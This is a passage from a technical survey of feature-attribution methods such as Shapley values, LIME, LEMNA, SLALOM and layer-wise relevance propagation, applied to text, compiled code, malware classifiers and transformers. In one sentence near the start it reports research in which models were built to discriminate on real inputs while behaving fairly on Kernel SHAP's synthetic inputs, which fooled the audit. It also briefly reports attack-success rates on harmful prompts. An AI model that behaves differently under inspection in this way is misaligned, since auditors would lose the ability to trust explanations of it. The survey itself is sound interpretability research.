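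In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues reject both versions as general measures of importance and call the choice between them a "catch-22". The conditional version requires a model of how the features depend on one another, and its scores change with which columns are included. Adding a third identical column to the example above would lower the score of the only feature that f uses from 0.5 to 0.33, because the three copies would share the credit equally. The marginal version depends on how a model behaves outside its training data. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, which made the explanations look fair.

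Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply even when features are independent. Suppose f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For someone with x = 1, the output is 2. The average output is 0, so the Shapley value of x is 2. This person might conclude that a higher x would raise the output further, but 2 is already the maximum. The Shapley value explains the difference from the average, not the effect of changing x, but it is easy to misread. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still used it to judge whether a model was ready for use.

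*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another option, using knowledge of how the features cause one another. In the duplicated example, the scores would depend on why the columns match. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ by hand does not change x₁, and the scores are 1 and 0. If x₂ causes x₁, the scores are 0.5 and 0.5, and x₂'s share is its indirect effect through x₁. This is attractive for a table with a known causal structure, but it is hard to see what the corresponding structure would be for the words of a sentence.

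### When the features are words

For text, LIME removes words at random. One of the classifiers that Ribeiro and colleagues explained used single words as features and ignored their order, so a document with some words missing was still a valid input. A transformer's output also depends on order and grammar. Deleting "keys" from "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" leaves an ungrammatical string, and replacing it with "key" makes the verb wrong. The noun and the verb are both plural, which makes them a partial case of the duplicated feature.

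Negation causes a different problem. Suppose a model rates the sentiment of "not bad" as 0.5, "bad" as −1, and both "not" and an empty text as 0. The Shapley value is 0.75 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad". These add up to 0.5, as they should, but the negative score for "bad" comes from the model's rating of "bad" on its own, which means the opposite of "not bad". Shapley values can also spread credit too evenly across an idiom. If a model recognises a reference to death only in the whole phrase "kicked the bucket", each word, including "the", gets a third of the credit.

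The conditional version would fill a gap with a plausible word, which keeps the sentence grammatical. But in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", that word will almost always be a plural verb, so the method gives the verb's plural form little credit. A plausible replacement can also reverse the meaning, as when "good" replaces "bad" after "not".

Language models do supply something that tables lack, namely probabilities for the missing values. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use these to score one prompt token at a time:

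A = log [P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown)]

The lower probability is an average over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how likely each token is at that position given the rest of the prompt. A language model normally gives the probability of a token based only on earlier tokens, so the calculation uses Bayes' rule to account for later ones.

This score is not a Shapley value, because it hides only one token and keeps all the others. As a result, it can understate the importance of duplicated information. In the example with f = x₁, both features would score zero, because when either one is hidden, the other still reveals its value. Similarly, if a prompt mentions a patient's age twice, both mentions could score close to zero even if the answer depends heavily on age.

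### Shapley values for prompts

Shapley values can share credit between duplicate features, but calculating them exactly requires considering every subset of the features, and a prompt of 30 words has more than a billion subsets. Recent methods therefore reduce the number of features to be credited, often by grouping tokens.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It groups image patches and removes each group as a whole by blocking attention to its tokens. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) uses a parser to group text into phrases, then computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that considers only combinations compatible with a given grouping. The paper applies this to text that a reward model scores, but the same grouping could keep an idiom in a prompt together. *TokenShapley* (2025)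 avoids sampling by computing exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour surrogate, but these aren't guaranteed to be right for the language model.

In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) used whole items in a list as players. They gave gpt-4.1-mini a list of symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. The payoff for each subset of symptoms was the similarity between the embeddings of the new answer and the answer to the full list. Items in a list are about the easiest case in language, since deleting one leaves a grammatical prompt. But symptoms depend on one another, so some subsets may describe unusual patients.

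Naudot and colleagues also identified a problem that ordinary classifiers don't have. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same subset can produce different answers. The Shapley formula adds each subset's payoff in some places and subtracts it in others. If the model answers afresh each time, these terms no longer cancel, and the scores may not add up to the total. Storing one answer per subset and reusing it solves this, though they warn that it makes the model look less random than it is. In their tests, the stored-answer version agreed most consistently with the full calculation, and removing one symptom at a time agreed least consistently. These tests only compared ways of calculating the scores, so they don't show whether any of the scores match what the model relied on.

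Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) came closer to testing that in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*. Their method, ConceptX, scores only content words and always leaves words such as "the" in place. To remove a word, it either deletes it or replaces it with a neutral word or an antonym. The word's score is the difference in average payoff between sampled prompts with and without it, a simplified relative of the Shapley value.

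One test used 240 prompts designed to produce stereotyped answers, each ending with "You are a woman." or "You are a man." ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half of the cases. TokenSHAP, an earlier method that scores every token, did so in fewer than a tenth. Part of the gap may arise because ConceptX ranks fewer words.

The results were more mixed when the researchers deleted the word each method ranked highest in film reviews and measured how far the predicted sentiment moved. With Mistral-7B, the best version of ConceptX shifted it by 0.253 and TokenSHAP by 0.236. With Gemma-3-4B, TokenSHAP had the larger effect, at 0.333 compared with 0.297 for ConceptX. Amara and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's reliance on words such as "not" and "without", and they acknowledge that ConceptX can overlook negation.

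Keeping the grammar intact didn't always help either. In a test on harmful prompts, the researchers removed the word that each method ranked highest. The share of successful attacks on Mistral-7B fell from 46.3% to 24.2% when ConceptX calculated its scores by deleting words, but only to 28.1% when it used neutral replacements. GPT-4o mini, which the researchers asked to name the responsible word, did better than every version of ConceptX and TokenSHAP in both this test and the sentiment test.

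In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) studied how individual adjectives in a prompt affect accuracy. Malmqvist treated 100 common adjectives as players in a game, with a payoff of 1 for a correct answer to a multiple-choice question and 0 for a wrong one. The study sampled 200 sets of adjectives for each of 285 questions and tested five models, including OpenAI's o3 and gpt-4o-mini. The adjective rankings were almost uncorrelated between models from different developers.

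Even within one model, the scores depended on the wording around the adjective. For gpt-4o-mini, "academic" scored −0.006 when the instruction came before the question, +0.009 when it came after, and +0.003 when the prompt asked the model to play an academic expert. Such small values could partly be noise, since the method estimates 100 coefficients from 200 right-or-wrong results per question. Malmqvist also found that adjectives could strengthen, weaken or reverse one another's effects in gpt-4o-mini. These interactions matter in the main experiment because its random sets, drawn from 100 adjectives, often contain dozens of them. The score for "academic" is therefore largely an average over prompts that hardly anyone would write.

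## Explaining classifiers of program code

The bytes of a compiled program depend on one another more strictly than the words of a sentence. Instructions for x86 processors, which run most PCs, vary in length, and the first bytes of an instruction determine how the processor reads the rest. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, point out that one wrongly decoded byte can put a disassembler, which turns bytes back into readable instructions, out of step with the actual program. A method that changes bytes independently can therefore test a model on something that is no longer a program.

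Security researchers tried early on to fix this problem. In *LEMNA*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) argued that explanation methods built for images rely on two assumptions that often fail in security: that features are independent, and that the model is close to linear around any given input. They designed their method, also called LEMNA, to work without either assumption.

### Finding where a function starts

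A compiled program is a long row of bytes with no marker between one function and the next, so analysing it requires finding the function starts first. Guo and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry information along it, to do this. Using a dataset of 2,200 programs, they trained one network for each of four compiler optimisation levels. Each network receives up to 200 bytes and gives every byte a probability of being a function start. Precision and recall were at least 98.5% at every level.

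In one example, the input contains the hexadecimal bytes 90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c, and the network gives 83 a probability of 0.99 of being the start of a function. The byte 90 is an instruction that does nothing, and compilers often insert several as padding to start the next function at a convenient address. LEMNA ranks the padding as the main reason for the prediction, which matches a rule that human analysts already use. A method that hides one byte at a time could miss the effect of the padding, or of any duplicated feature, because the other copies remain.

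The second test case was a classifier of malicious PDF files, trained on about 10,000 documents. Its input is a table row with 135 features, such as whether the file contains JavaScript, and the order of the columns has no meaning.

### How LEMNA works

Like LIME, LEMNA fits a surrogate to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, in this case 500 copies with random features nullified. But instead of one linear model, it fits a mixture of K linear models:

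y = Σ_k π_k (β_k · x + ε_k)

Here β_k holds the coefficients of linear model k, π_k is its weight in the mixture and ε_k is a random error with variance σ_k². Guo and colleagues used six linear models because several together can approximate a curved function that a single one can't.

Nobody knows in advance which altered copy belongs to which linear model, so LEMNA uses expectation maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It begins with a guess at all the parameters. The first step then calculates how well each linear model accounts for each copy, compared with the others:

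z_ik = π_k N(y_i | β_k · x_i, σ_k²) / Σ_m π_m N(y_i | β_m · x_i, σ_m²)

N is the density of a normal distribution, so z_ik is large when model k predicts an output close to y_i. The second step refits each linear model to the copies the first step assigned to it and updates the weights and variances. The two steps repeat until the assignments settle.

To deal with dependent features, LEMNA adds a constraint whenever it refits the coefficients:

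Σ_j |β_kj − β_k(j−1)| ≤ S

LEMNA uses the fused lasso, a statistical technique that limits the total difference between neighbouring coefficients. A small threshold S pushes neighbours towards the same coefficient, so LEMNA credits a run of padding bytes as a group. It then picks the linear model that best approximates the classifier near the original input and ranks the features by that model's coefficients.

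The user has to choose S. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.0001 for bytes, which they regarded as highly dependent, and to 10,000 for PDF features, which they regarded as relatively independent. The limit of 10,000 is practically no limit, but 0.0001 is extremely strict. Because S limits the sum of all the differences, the largest and smallest of the 200 coefficients in a linear model can be at most 0.0001 apart, and LEMNA has to rank the features by differences within that range. The user, rather than LEMNA, determines how the features are assumed to depend on one another, first through their order and then through S.

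The fused lasso is also a narrow fix. LEMNA still creates its altered copies by nullifying features independently, so it still tests the classifier on impossible inputs. (If nullifying a byte means setting it to zero, the result isn't blank, because 00 is the first byte of an x86 addition instruction.) Two bytes with a shared coefficient β also still contribute a sum, β(x₂ + x₃). If a network reacts only when both bytes are present, no single linear model can express that, even with the fused lasso.

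### Which part of the fix helped?

In their own tests, Guo and colleagues found that LEMNA's surrogates matched the classifiers much more closely than LIME's did. They compared the classifier's output for each test input with the output of the fitted surrogate. Across the five classifiers, the root mean square error ranged from 0.0102 to 0.0264 for LEMNA and from 0.1178 to 0.1784 for LIME.

A close fit is less impressive when the surrogate has many parameters. Guo and colleagues give the number of parameters as K × (2 + M) for K mixture components and M features. The mixture for the PDF classifier therefore has 822 parameters, which LEMNA fits to only 500 altered copies. LIME's single linear model has about 136 parameters.

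Their other tests are better evidence because they run altered inputs through the classifier itself. When they nullified the five bytes that LEMNA ranked highest, the function-start networks kept their original answer in at most 25% of cases. When they instead kept only the top five bytes and filled the rest of the sequence with random values, the networks gave their original answer in 85% to 90% of cases. LEMNA beat both LIME and random selection in all the tests. On PDF malware, LIME did no better than random selection, which Guo and colleagues attribute to sparse features that make the classifier's decision boundary uneven.

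The PDF result also helps separate the effects of LEMNA's two changes. The fused lasso was effectively switched off there, so LEMNA's advantage on PDF files must come from something else, most likely the mixture. On bytes, both changes were active. Guo and colleagues' published sensitivity results for S compare only 0.0001 with 0.001, both very strict, and show almost no difference. It is therefore unclear how much the fused lasso, the part meant to handle dependence, contributed.

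Guo and colleagues used the explanations to reduce a classifier's errors. For each error, they took the five most misleading features, replaced them with random values in new training examples, and retrained the network. At the O2 optimisation level, missed function starts fell from 107 to 59 and false alarms from 129 to 62, in a test set of about 4.2 million bytes. They compared the networks only before and after retraining, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

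### A comparison with less favourable results

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared LEMNA with five other methods on four security systems. One of the five was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network while keeping its total constant. Two of the systems detect malicious Android apps, one from a list of features and the other from the app's bytecode. The third detects malicious PDF files from the same 135 features that Guo and colleagues used, and the fourth looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ source code.

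To measure accuracy, they removed the highest-ranked features step by step and recorded the classifier's score for its original answer. The first four columns of the table give the area under the curve of that score. A lower area is better because it means the score fell faster. Sparsity is higher when a method gives most features a relevance close to zero. Stability is the average overlap between the top features in repeated runs on the same input. The last three columns are averages over the four systems.

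| Method | Android features | PDF features | Android bytecode | Source code | Sparsity | Stability | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
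| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |

Warnecke and colleagues judged integrated gradients and LRP the best overall. Neither was designed for security, but both can use the network's internal parameters, which LEMNA deliberately does not use. LIME does not use them either, so it is the fairer comparison, and LEMNA was less accurate than LIME on all four systems. LEMNA's explanations were also the least sparse of the six methods. For one malicious Android app, LEMNA gave 2,048 instructions a relevance above 0.2 on a normalised scale, while LRP gave only 14 instructions a relevance that high. On the source-code system, Warnecke and colleagues attribute the lack of sparsity to the fused lasso, which is designed to spread relevance over neighbouring tokens.

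*Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020) also reports poor stability for LEMNA on Android malware. LEMNA's average score was below 0.4, the worst of five methods, while LIME and SHAP reached around 0.85 on some tasks.

The comparison also revealed an unstated assumption that LEMNA had inherited from LIME. Both methods need some of the altered copies to change class, or the surrogate has nothing to fit. Deleting parts of a dog photograph will usually stop the classifier from recognising a dog, but deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. In the feature-based Android system, only 31% of harmless apps had at least 5% of their altered copies classified as malware. For the rest, the explanation can be empty.

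The two papers disagree about PDF files. Guo and colleagues found LIME useless there and LEMNA good, while Warnecke and colleagues found LIME close to the best methods and LEMNA well behind. The latter group wrote their own version of LEMNA with three linear models instead of six, used a different network, and configured LIME in their own way. Any of these changes could explain the disagreement, and neither paper shows which one does. At the very least, LEMNA's advantage over LIME isn't robust to such changes.

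Both papers also rely on removing features, which is a doubtful test for code. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a snippet that a vulnerability detector had flagged. Deleting the 20% of words ranked highest by the plain gradient lowered the detector's score by 72.33%, and using integrated gradients lowered it by 72.39%. Deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88.13%. Whichever words are deleted, the broken code is unlike the code the detector was trained on, much as sentences full of zero vectors were unlike BERT's training data. This is a bigger problem for Warnecke and colleagues' accuracy table, which has no row for random selection, than for Guo and colleagues, whose method beat random selection.

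### Neighbours in the file and neighbours in the program

LEMNA replaced the assumption that features are independent with one that related features are adjacent. This works well for finding function starts, since padding and a function's first instructions lie right next to the boundary, but less well for other questions about programs. Raff and colleagues compare software to a Choose Your Own Adventure book, because jump instructions can make two instructions run one after the other even when their bytes are far apart, and adjacent instructions need not run in byte order.

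Suppose a linear model has seven coefficients, one for each byte, and only two bytes matter, each with a coefficient of 0.4. If these are the second and third bytes, the coefficients are 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the absolute differences between neighbours add up to 0.8. If they are the second and sixth bytes, the differences add up to 1.6. A fused lasso that limits this sum to S = 0.8 can represent the adjacent pair exactly but not the distant one. To keep the distant pair within the limit, it could halve both coefficients, or it could give 0.4 to every byte from the second to the sixth, including three that have no effect.

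Malware detectors often draw a program's bytes as an image, which puts bytes that are far apart in the file next to each other. If each row holds 256 bytes, byte 1 sits directly above byte 257, and changing the row width puts a different byte below it. *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025), a survey of this approach, describes work that explains such classifiers with Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map over the image. A bright patch in the map covers bytes from several separate parts of the file.

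An explanation has to describe the model, and the model may depend on the order of the code in the file. *Fool Me If You Can* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that judge whether two pieces of compiled code do the same thing, by rearranging blocks of instructions without changing the program's behaviour. BinShot, a transformer that receives no information about the possible paths through the code, was vulnerable to the reordering, while two older models that do receive it were more resilient. For a model like BinShot, position in the file is part of the explanation, even though it is irrelevant to what the program does. But attention can connect distant instructions directly, so a constraint on adjacent coefficients could still hide part of what a transformer uses.

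### Transformers and program graphs

*Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes a transformer that classifies malware from its bytes alone, without hand-built features, with an accuracy of 98.35%. There is less research on explaining such models. *SoK* (2026) surveys 246 papers on AI for analysing compiled programs, of which 78 have detecting malware or sorting it into families as their main task, and only four are on explanation.

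Changing the input can make adjacency more meaningful. The classifier in *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) feeds blocks of code to a transformer in the order of execution rather than their order in the file. Adjacent blocks in the sequence then run one after another, which is closer to what the fused lasso needs, although a value set in one block may still matter only many blocks later.

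Other researchers replace the sequence with a graph, in which blocks of code are the nodes and possible jumps are the edges. An explanation is then a part of the graph, and related blocks don't have to be close together in the file. But a disassembler or a similar tool has to build the graph, and *SoK* warns that models inherit the errors of these tools. It therefore matters whether small changes to the graph affect an explanation. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) makes small changes that leave the prediction the same and measures how much the quality of the explanation varies.

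Explanations based on a program's graph can also differ in how finely they divide the program. *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares explanations that highlight blocks with explanations that highlight individual assembly instructions. The fidelity score, which is higher when removing the highlighted part changes the prediction more, was 0.675 for blocks but 0.030 for instructions, so removing the highlighted instructions made almost no difference.

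## Additive scores in networks that average and normalise

Independence is a property of the data and additivity is a property of the function the model computes, so either can hold without the other. In the house example, y = 3a + 2b is additive even though floor area and number of rooms depend on each other. Words drawn at random from a list are independent, but a model can combine them in a way that can't be written as a sum of one term per word. More realistic samples help with dependent features, but they can't make a model additive.

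In a transformer, attention and normalisation both work against additivity, because attention takes averages and normalisation divides a whole vector by its own size.

### A sum that attention can't compute

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that a slightly simplified transformer can't compute an additive function of its tokens. Such a function has the form

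F(t₁, …, t_n) = b + Σ_i w_i(t_i)

where b is a fixed offset and w_i(t) is the weight of token t at position i. In the simplest case, a token has the same weight everywhere.

The theorem has three conditions. The model must accept sequences of at least two tokens. The additive function must give at least one token a non-zero weight at the second position or later, which rules out constant functions and functions of the first token alone. The transformer must have no positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. Under these conditions, no choice of parameters makes the transformer match the additive function on every sequence up to the maximum length. This holds for any number of layers. It applies to models like BERT, where each position can draw on all the others, and to models like GPT-2, where each position can draw only on earlier ones.

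The proof repeats a single token. In the sequences "good", "good good" and "good good good", every position starts with the same vector. Attention takes a weighted average of identical vectors with weights that sum to one, so the result is that same vector, however many copies there are. The later steps receive the same input each time and give the same output. If "good" alone scores 2 and the offset is zero, an additive model has to give "good good" 4, but the transformer gives it 2. (This isn't necessarily a defect, as Leemann and colleagues acknowledge. A review that repeats a compliment is not twice as positive.)

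Real transformers do have information about position, so they can distinguish the three sequences. Leemann and colleagues reply that the feed-forward block would then have to undo the averaging for every possible sequence, which they consider infeasible for a network of reasonable size. A start token could also make addition possible, and the proof doesn't cover this case because it compares sequences made of a single repeated token. If every input begins with the same special token and attention weights all positions equally, that token's share of the average is 1/(n + 1) for a text of n words. A later step could in principle use this share to turn the average back into a sum. The theorem therefore shows that BERT and GPT-2 don't add by default, but it doesn't prove that they can't. Experiments have to show whether they learn to.

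Leemann and colleagues trained unmodified models, with positional embeddings, on artificial texts. They drew words independently from a list of ten, gave each word a fixed weight between −1.5 and 1.5, and generated the labels from the sum of the weights, so the data satisfied both independence and additivity. They tested the models on repetitions of the word "perfect". An ordinary fully connected network learned the sum fairly well, while BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave almost the same output regardless of the number of copies. Long runs of one word would be very rare in the training data, so unfamiliarity may have contributed, but the fully connected network did fairly well on the same unfamiliar inputs.

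The error also affected the explanations. The correct score for each "perfect" was 1.5. SHAP came close to this for the fully connected network, but for BERT and GPT-2 its scores were too high in short sequences and too low in long ones. This is expected when a method divides a nearly constant output among more copies of the word.

### Two numbers for each word

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate model that averages as attention does. They call it SLALOM, short for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. Each token t has a value v(t), which is the model's output when the token stands alone, and an importance s(t), which determines how much the token counts beside others. The output is a weighted mean of the values:

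F(t₁, …, t_n) = Σ_i α_i v(t_i), with α_i = exp(s(t_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(t_j))

Suppose a text has two tokens with values +2 and −2 and importances 0 and ln 3. The exponentials are 1 and 3, so the weights are ¼ and ¾, and the output is ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1. Adding the two values would give 0. With a second copy of the positive token, the two copies have a combined weight of ⅖ and the negative token has ⅗, so the output rises to −0.4. The extra copy adds 0.6, although the token scores 2 on its own.

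This example also shows how to recover the two numbers from a model that has this form. The output for a single token is that token's value. For the pair, an output of −1 lies three-quarters of the way from +2 to −2, so the second token has three times the weight of the first, and their importances differ by ln 3. Only differences in importance affect the output, so the method fixes the sum of the importances. For a vocabulary of V tokens, 2V − 1 runs of the model are enough. This procedure is numerically unstable, so in practice Leemann and colleagues fit the numbers to many more runs. A fast version uses random pairs of tokens, and a more accurate one uses copies of the text with some tokens removed.

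The accuracy test removed up to ten random tokens from each text and used the explanation to predict the change in the model's output. SLALOM's accurate version had a mean squared error up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method, an adaptation of layer-wise relevance propagation. LIME and SHAP did about as well as that adaptation. SLALOM has the advantage of using two numbers per token instead of one, and its accurate version learns from the same kind of removals that the test uses. But LIME also learns from removals, so the comparison with LIME is reasonably fair.

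The gap almost vanished when only the order of the tokens mattered. In one test on film reviews, the researchers added the tokens back in order of their scores and measured how far the output remained from its target. Averaged over three models, the error was 0.032 for both SHAP and SLALOM (after conversion to one score per token) and 0.041 for relevance propagation. LIME averaged 0.094, mainly because of GPT-2; on BERT it was within 0.001 of the best result. Methods that assume additivity can thus rank words well even when they predict the size of a change badly. For the same number of samples, SLALOM took 2 to 4 seconds per text and SHAP took 11.6. Relevance propagation took 0.02 seconds.

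SLALOM gives a token the same value and importance wherever it appears, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". It also doesn't score phrases, so it can't reproduce the earlier example of a model that rates "not" as 0, "bad" as −1 and "not bad" as 0.5. Any weighted mean of 0 and −1 is at most 0. Leemann and colleagues advise against using SLALOM for linear models and recommend it only where attention-like averaging is known to occur. On Mamba, a language model without attention, its importance scores were slightly worse than chance at predicting which words human readers had marked as relevant.

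### Passing relevance backwards

LIME and SHAP treat the model as a single function and divide its output among the inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the output step by step, from each layer to the one before it, so it needs an additive description of each operation rather than of the whole network. According to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early paper adapting the method to transformers, LRP's inventors designed it to score individual pixels in image classifiers.

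The method starts with the output score and calls it relevance. For a linear layer that computes z_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j, the basic rule gives input a_j

R_j = Σ_i (w_ij a_j / Σ_k w_ik a_k) × R_i

The fraction is the input's share of z_i. In the model y = 3a + 2b with a = 2 and b = 5, the shares are 6/16 and 10/16, so an output of 16 splits into 6 and 10. Because the shares for each output sum to one, the total doesn't change:

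Σ_j R_j = Σ_i R_i

If this conservation rule holds in every layer, the scores of the pixels or words add up to the model's output, as the completeness property guarantees for integrated gradients. In practice, a layer's constant terms absorb a little of the relevance. Activation functions such as ReLU, which act on one number at a time, pass their relevance on unchanged.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) used this framework to find where an older method, gradient × input, goes wrong. They showed that the method is itself a form of relevance propagation whose rule follows from the chain rule, so one can check whether the total of its scores stays the same from layer to layer.

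### Why normalisation cancels the scores

The total of gradient × input depends on what happens to the output when all the inputs grow together. Suppose that multiplying every input by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^k, for some fixed k:

f(cx) = c^k f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to c and then setting c = 1 gives

Σ_i x_i × ∂f/∂x_i = k × f(x)

The left side is the sum of the gradient × input scores. In a ReLU network without constant terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so k = 1 and the scores sum to the output exactly. For a product ab, k = 2 and the scores sum to twice the output, which is why the term ab counted double in the model y = 3a + 2b + ab. Normalisation divides a vector by its own size. Doubling the vector therefore leaves the result unchanged, so k = 0 and the scores sum to zero whatever the output is.

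For f = a / √(a² + b²) with a = 3 and b = 4, the divisor is 5 and the output is 0.6. The slopes are 0.128 for a and −0.096 for b, and multiplying each by its input gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384. Both scores are reasonable as measures of sensitivity, since a larger a raises the output and a larger b lowers it. They don't make sense as shares of the output, because they sum to 0 rather than 0.6.

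In practice, normalisation layers add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues derived that LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, preserves a share of relevance equal to ε / (ε + variance). With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, this share is about one part in a million.

Attention also breaks conservation, but less predictably. An input vector affects the average directly, as one of the vectors being averaged, and indirectly, by helping to set the weights. Gradient × input counts both effects, and Ali and colleagues showed that the total is off by a term that depends on how the vectors and the attention scores vary together. In a transformer trained to recognise handwritten digits, the sums of the scores were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they were supposed to explain.

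### Holding part of the network constant

Ali and colleagues fix both problems by treating the divisor in each normalisation layer and the weights in each attention head as constants when computing the gradient. Each operation is then linear, so k = 1. In the example, the divisor is fixed at 5, so a gets 3/5 = 0.6 and b gets 0. The scores now sum to the output, but b's score of 0 does not reflect its large effect, since removing b would raise the output from 0.6 to 1.

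The repaired scores added up to the model's output, apart from small losses that probably came from constant terms. They also ranked words better. Ali and colleagues started with a text of "unknown" tokens, restored the real words in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of the correct answer's probability. On the film reviews of SST-2, this area was 0.847 for plain gradient × input, 0.855 with constant attention weights, 0.907 with constant divisors and 0.908 with both. The change to normalisation accounted for nearly all of the gain. Using both also gave the largest area on each of the other eight datasets.

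Constant attention weights mean that the method gives no credit for where the model looks. If a question word causes attention to land on a name in the text, the name receives the relevance and the question word receives none through that head. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore pass relevance through the weights as well. They keep the constant divisor for normalisation. Where attention multiplies a weight by a vector, each factor gets half of the relevance, which removes the double counting of products. For the softmax they use a linear approximation at the current input:

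R_i = x_i × (R′_i − p_i Σ_j R′_j)

Here x_i is the attention score that goes into the softmax, p_i is the weight that comes out, and R′_i is the relevance of that weight. The rule doesn't fully conserve relevance. Even if all scores are zero, the softmax gives each of N positions a weight of 1/N, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that this constant part belongs to no input.

They tested the method by removing tokens, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves, where a larger area is better. For next-word prediction with the language model Llama 2 7B, the method scored 10.93, compared with 7.85 for Ali and colleagues' rules, 4.05 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for gradient × input. On an image transformer, the two sets of rules scored almost the same (6.19 and 6.06) when both used a variant of the linear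 rule that favours positive contributions. Ali and colleagues' version scored only 2.53 with the basic linear rule, so the choice of linear rule mattered far more here than the treatment of attention.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rule for products is flawed because its scores depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose a model computes x₁x₂x₃ for the inputs 2, 3 and 4, with an output of 24. If it multiplies the first two numbers first, the third gets half the relevance and the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24. In a test on two small attention networks that shared weights and differed only in the order of multiplication, AttnLRP's scores for one network had a correlation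 of 0.79 with its scores for the other, while integrated gradients gave identical scores for both.

You and colleagues then compared the methods' scores with the effect of masking each token in turn in BERT. On SST, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for Ali and colleagues' rules. On longer film reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. When tokens were removed cumulatively on SST, however, AttnLRP did slightly better than Ali and colleagues' rules, and also better than the ranking from masking single tokens. A method can do well on one test and poorly on the other because, in a model that isn't additive, the effects of removing single words don't add up to the effect of removing many. Masking single tokens is also an imperfect standard, since it understates the importance of information that occurs twice.

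### A zero total behind a convincing picture

New architectures keep adding operations that LRP has no rule for. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions for transformers ignored positional encoding, and that this omission also violates conservation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method left out the rule for activation functions in the feed-forward blocks, so results attributed to the same method may come from different calculations.

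*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) shows that a severe failure of this kind can go unnoticed. The paper applied AttnLRP without new rules to five image transformers that merge patches, restrict attention to windows or change the attention formula. The total relevance was 0.00 times the output on four of them and 3.08 times the output on the fifth, Swin-B. The maps still looked good, with the highest-scoring pixel on the object in 80% to 98% of images. The 98% was for Swin-B, where the paper's own method reached 96%. Scores that sum to zero still have a maximum, and most of the objects were large and central, so even a fixed blob in the middle of the image does very well on this test.

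One cause was that the software could run a normalisation layer without the constant-divisor rule. A single such layer sets the total for each token to zero, and the program reports no error. A widely used library of image models defines its own versions of these layers, so a general fix doesn't apply to them. Nishankar and colleagues therefore added a check that stops the calculation if any normalisation layer runs without its rule.

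Nishankar and colleagues also sort all operations into four kinds (linear maps, products, normalisations and rearrangements), with one rule for each. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) similarly attaches rules to the basic operations that the software records, so that a new type of layer doesn't need its own rule. With Nishankar and colleagues' rules, the totals on the five models ranged from 0.13 to 0.77 times the output. These totals are better than zero but well short of equalling the output, and it is still unclear how large a loss a user should accept.

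As with completeness, a correct total doesn't show that a map is right. A method that gave every pixel an equal share of the output would conserve relevance perfectly without showing which pixels mattered. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also compared their scores with sampled Shapley values for regions of the image. The rank correlations on three models were 0.42 to 0.53 for their scores and 0.19 to 0.28 for integrated gradients.

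### Relevance as a shortcut for experiments

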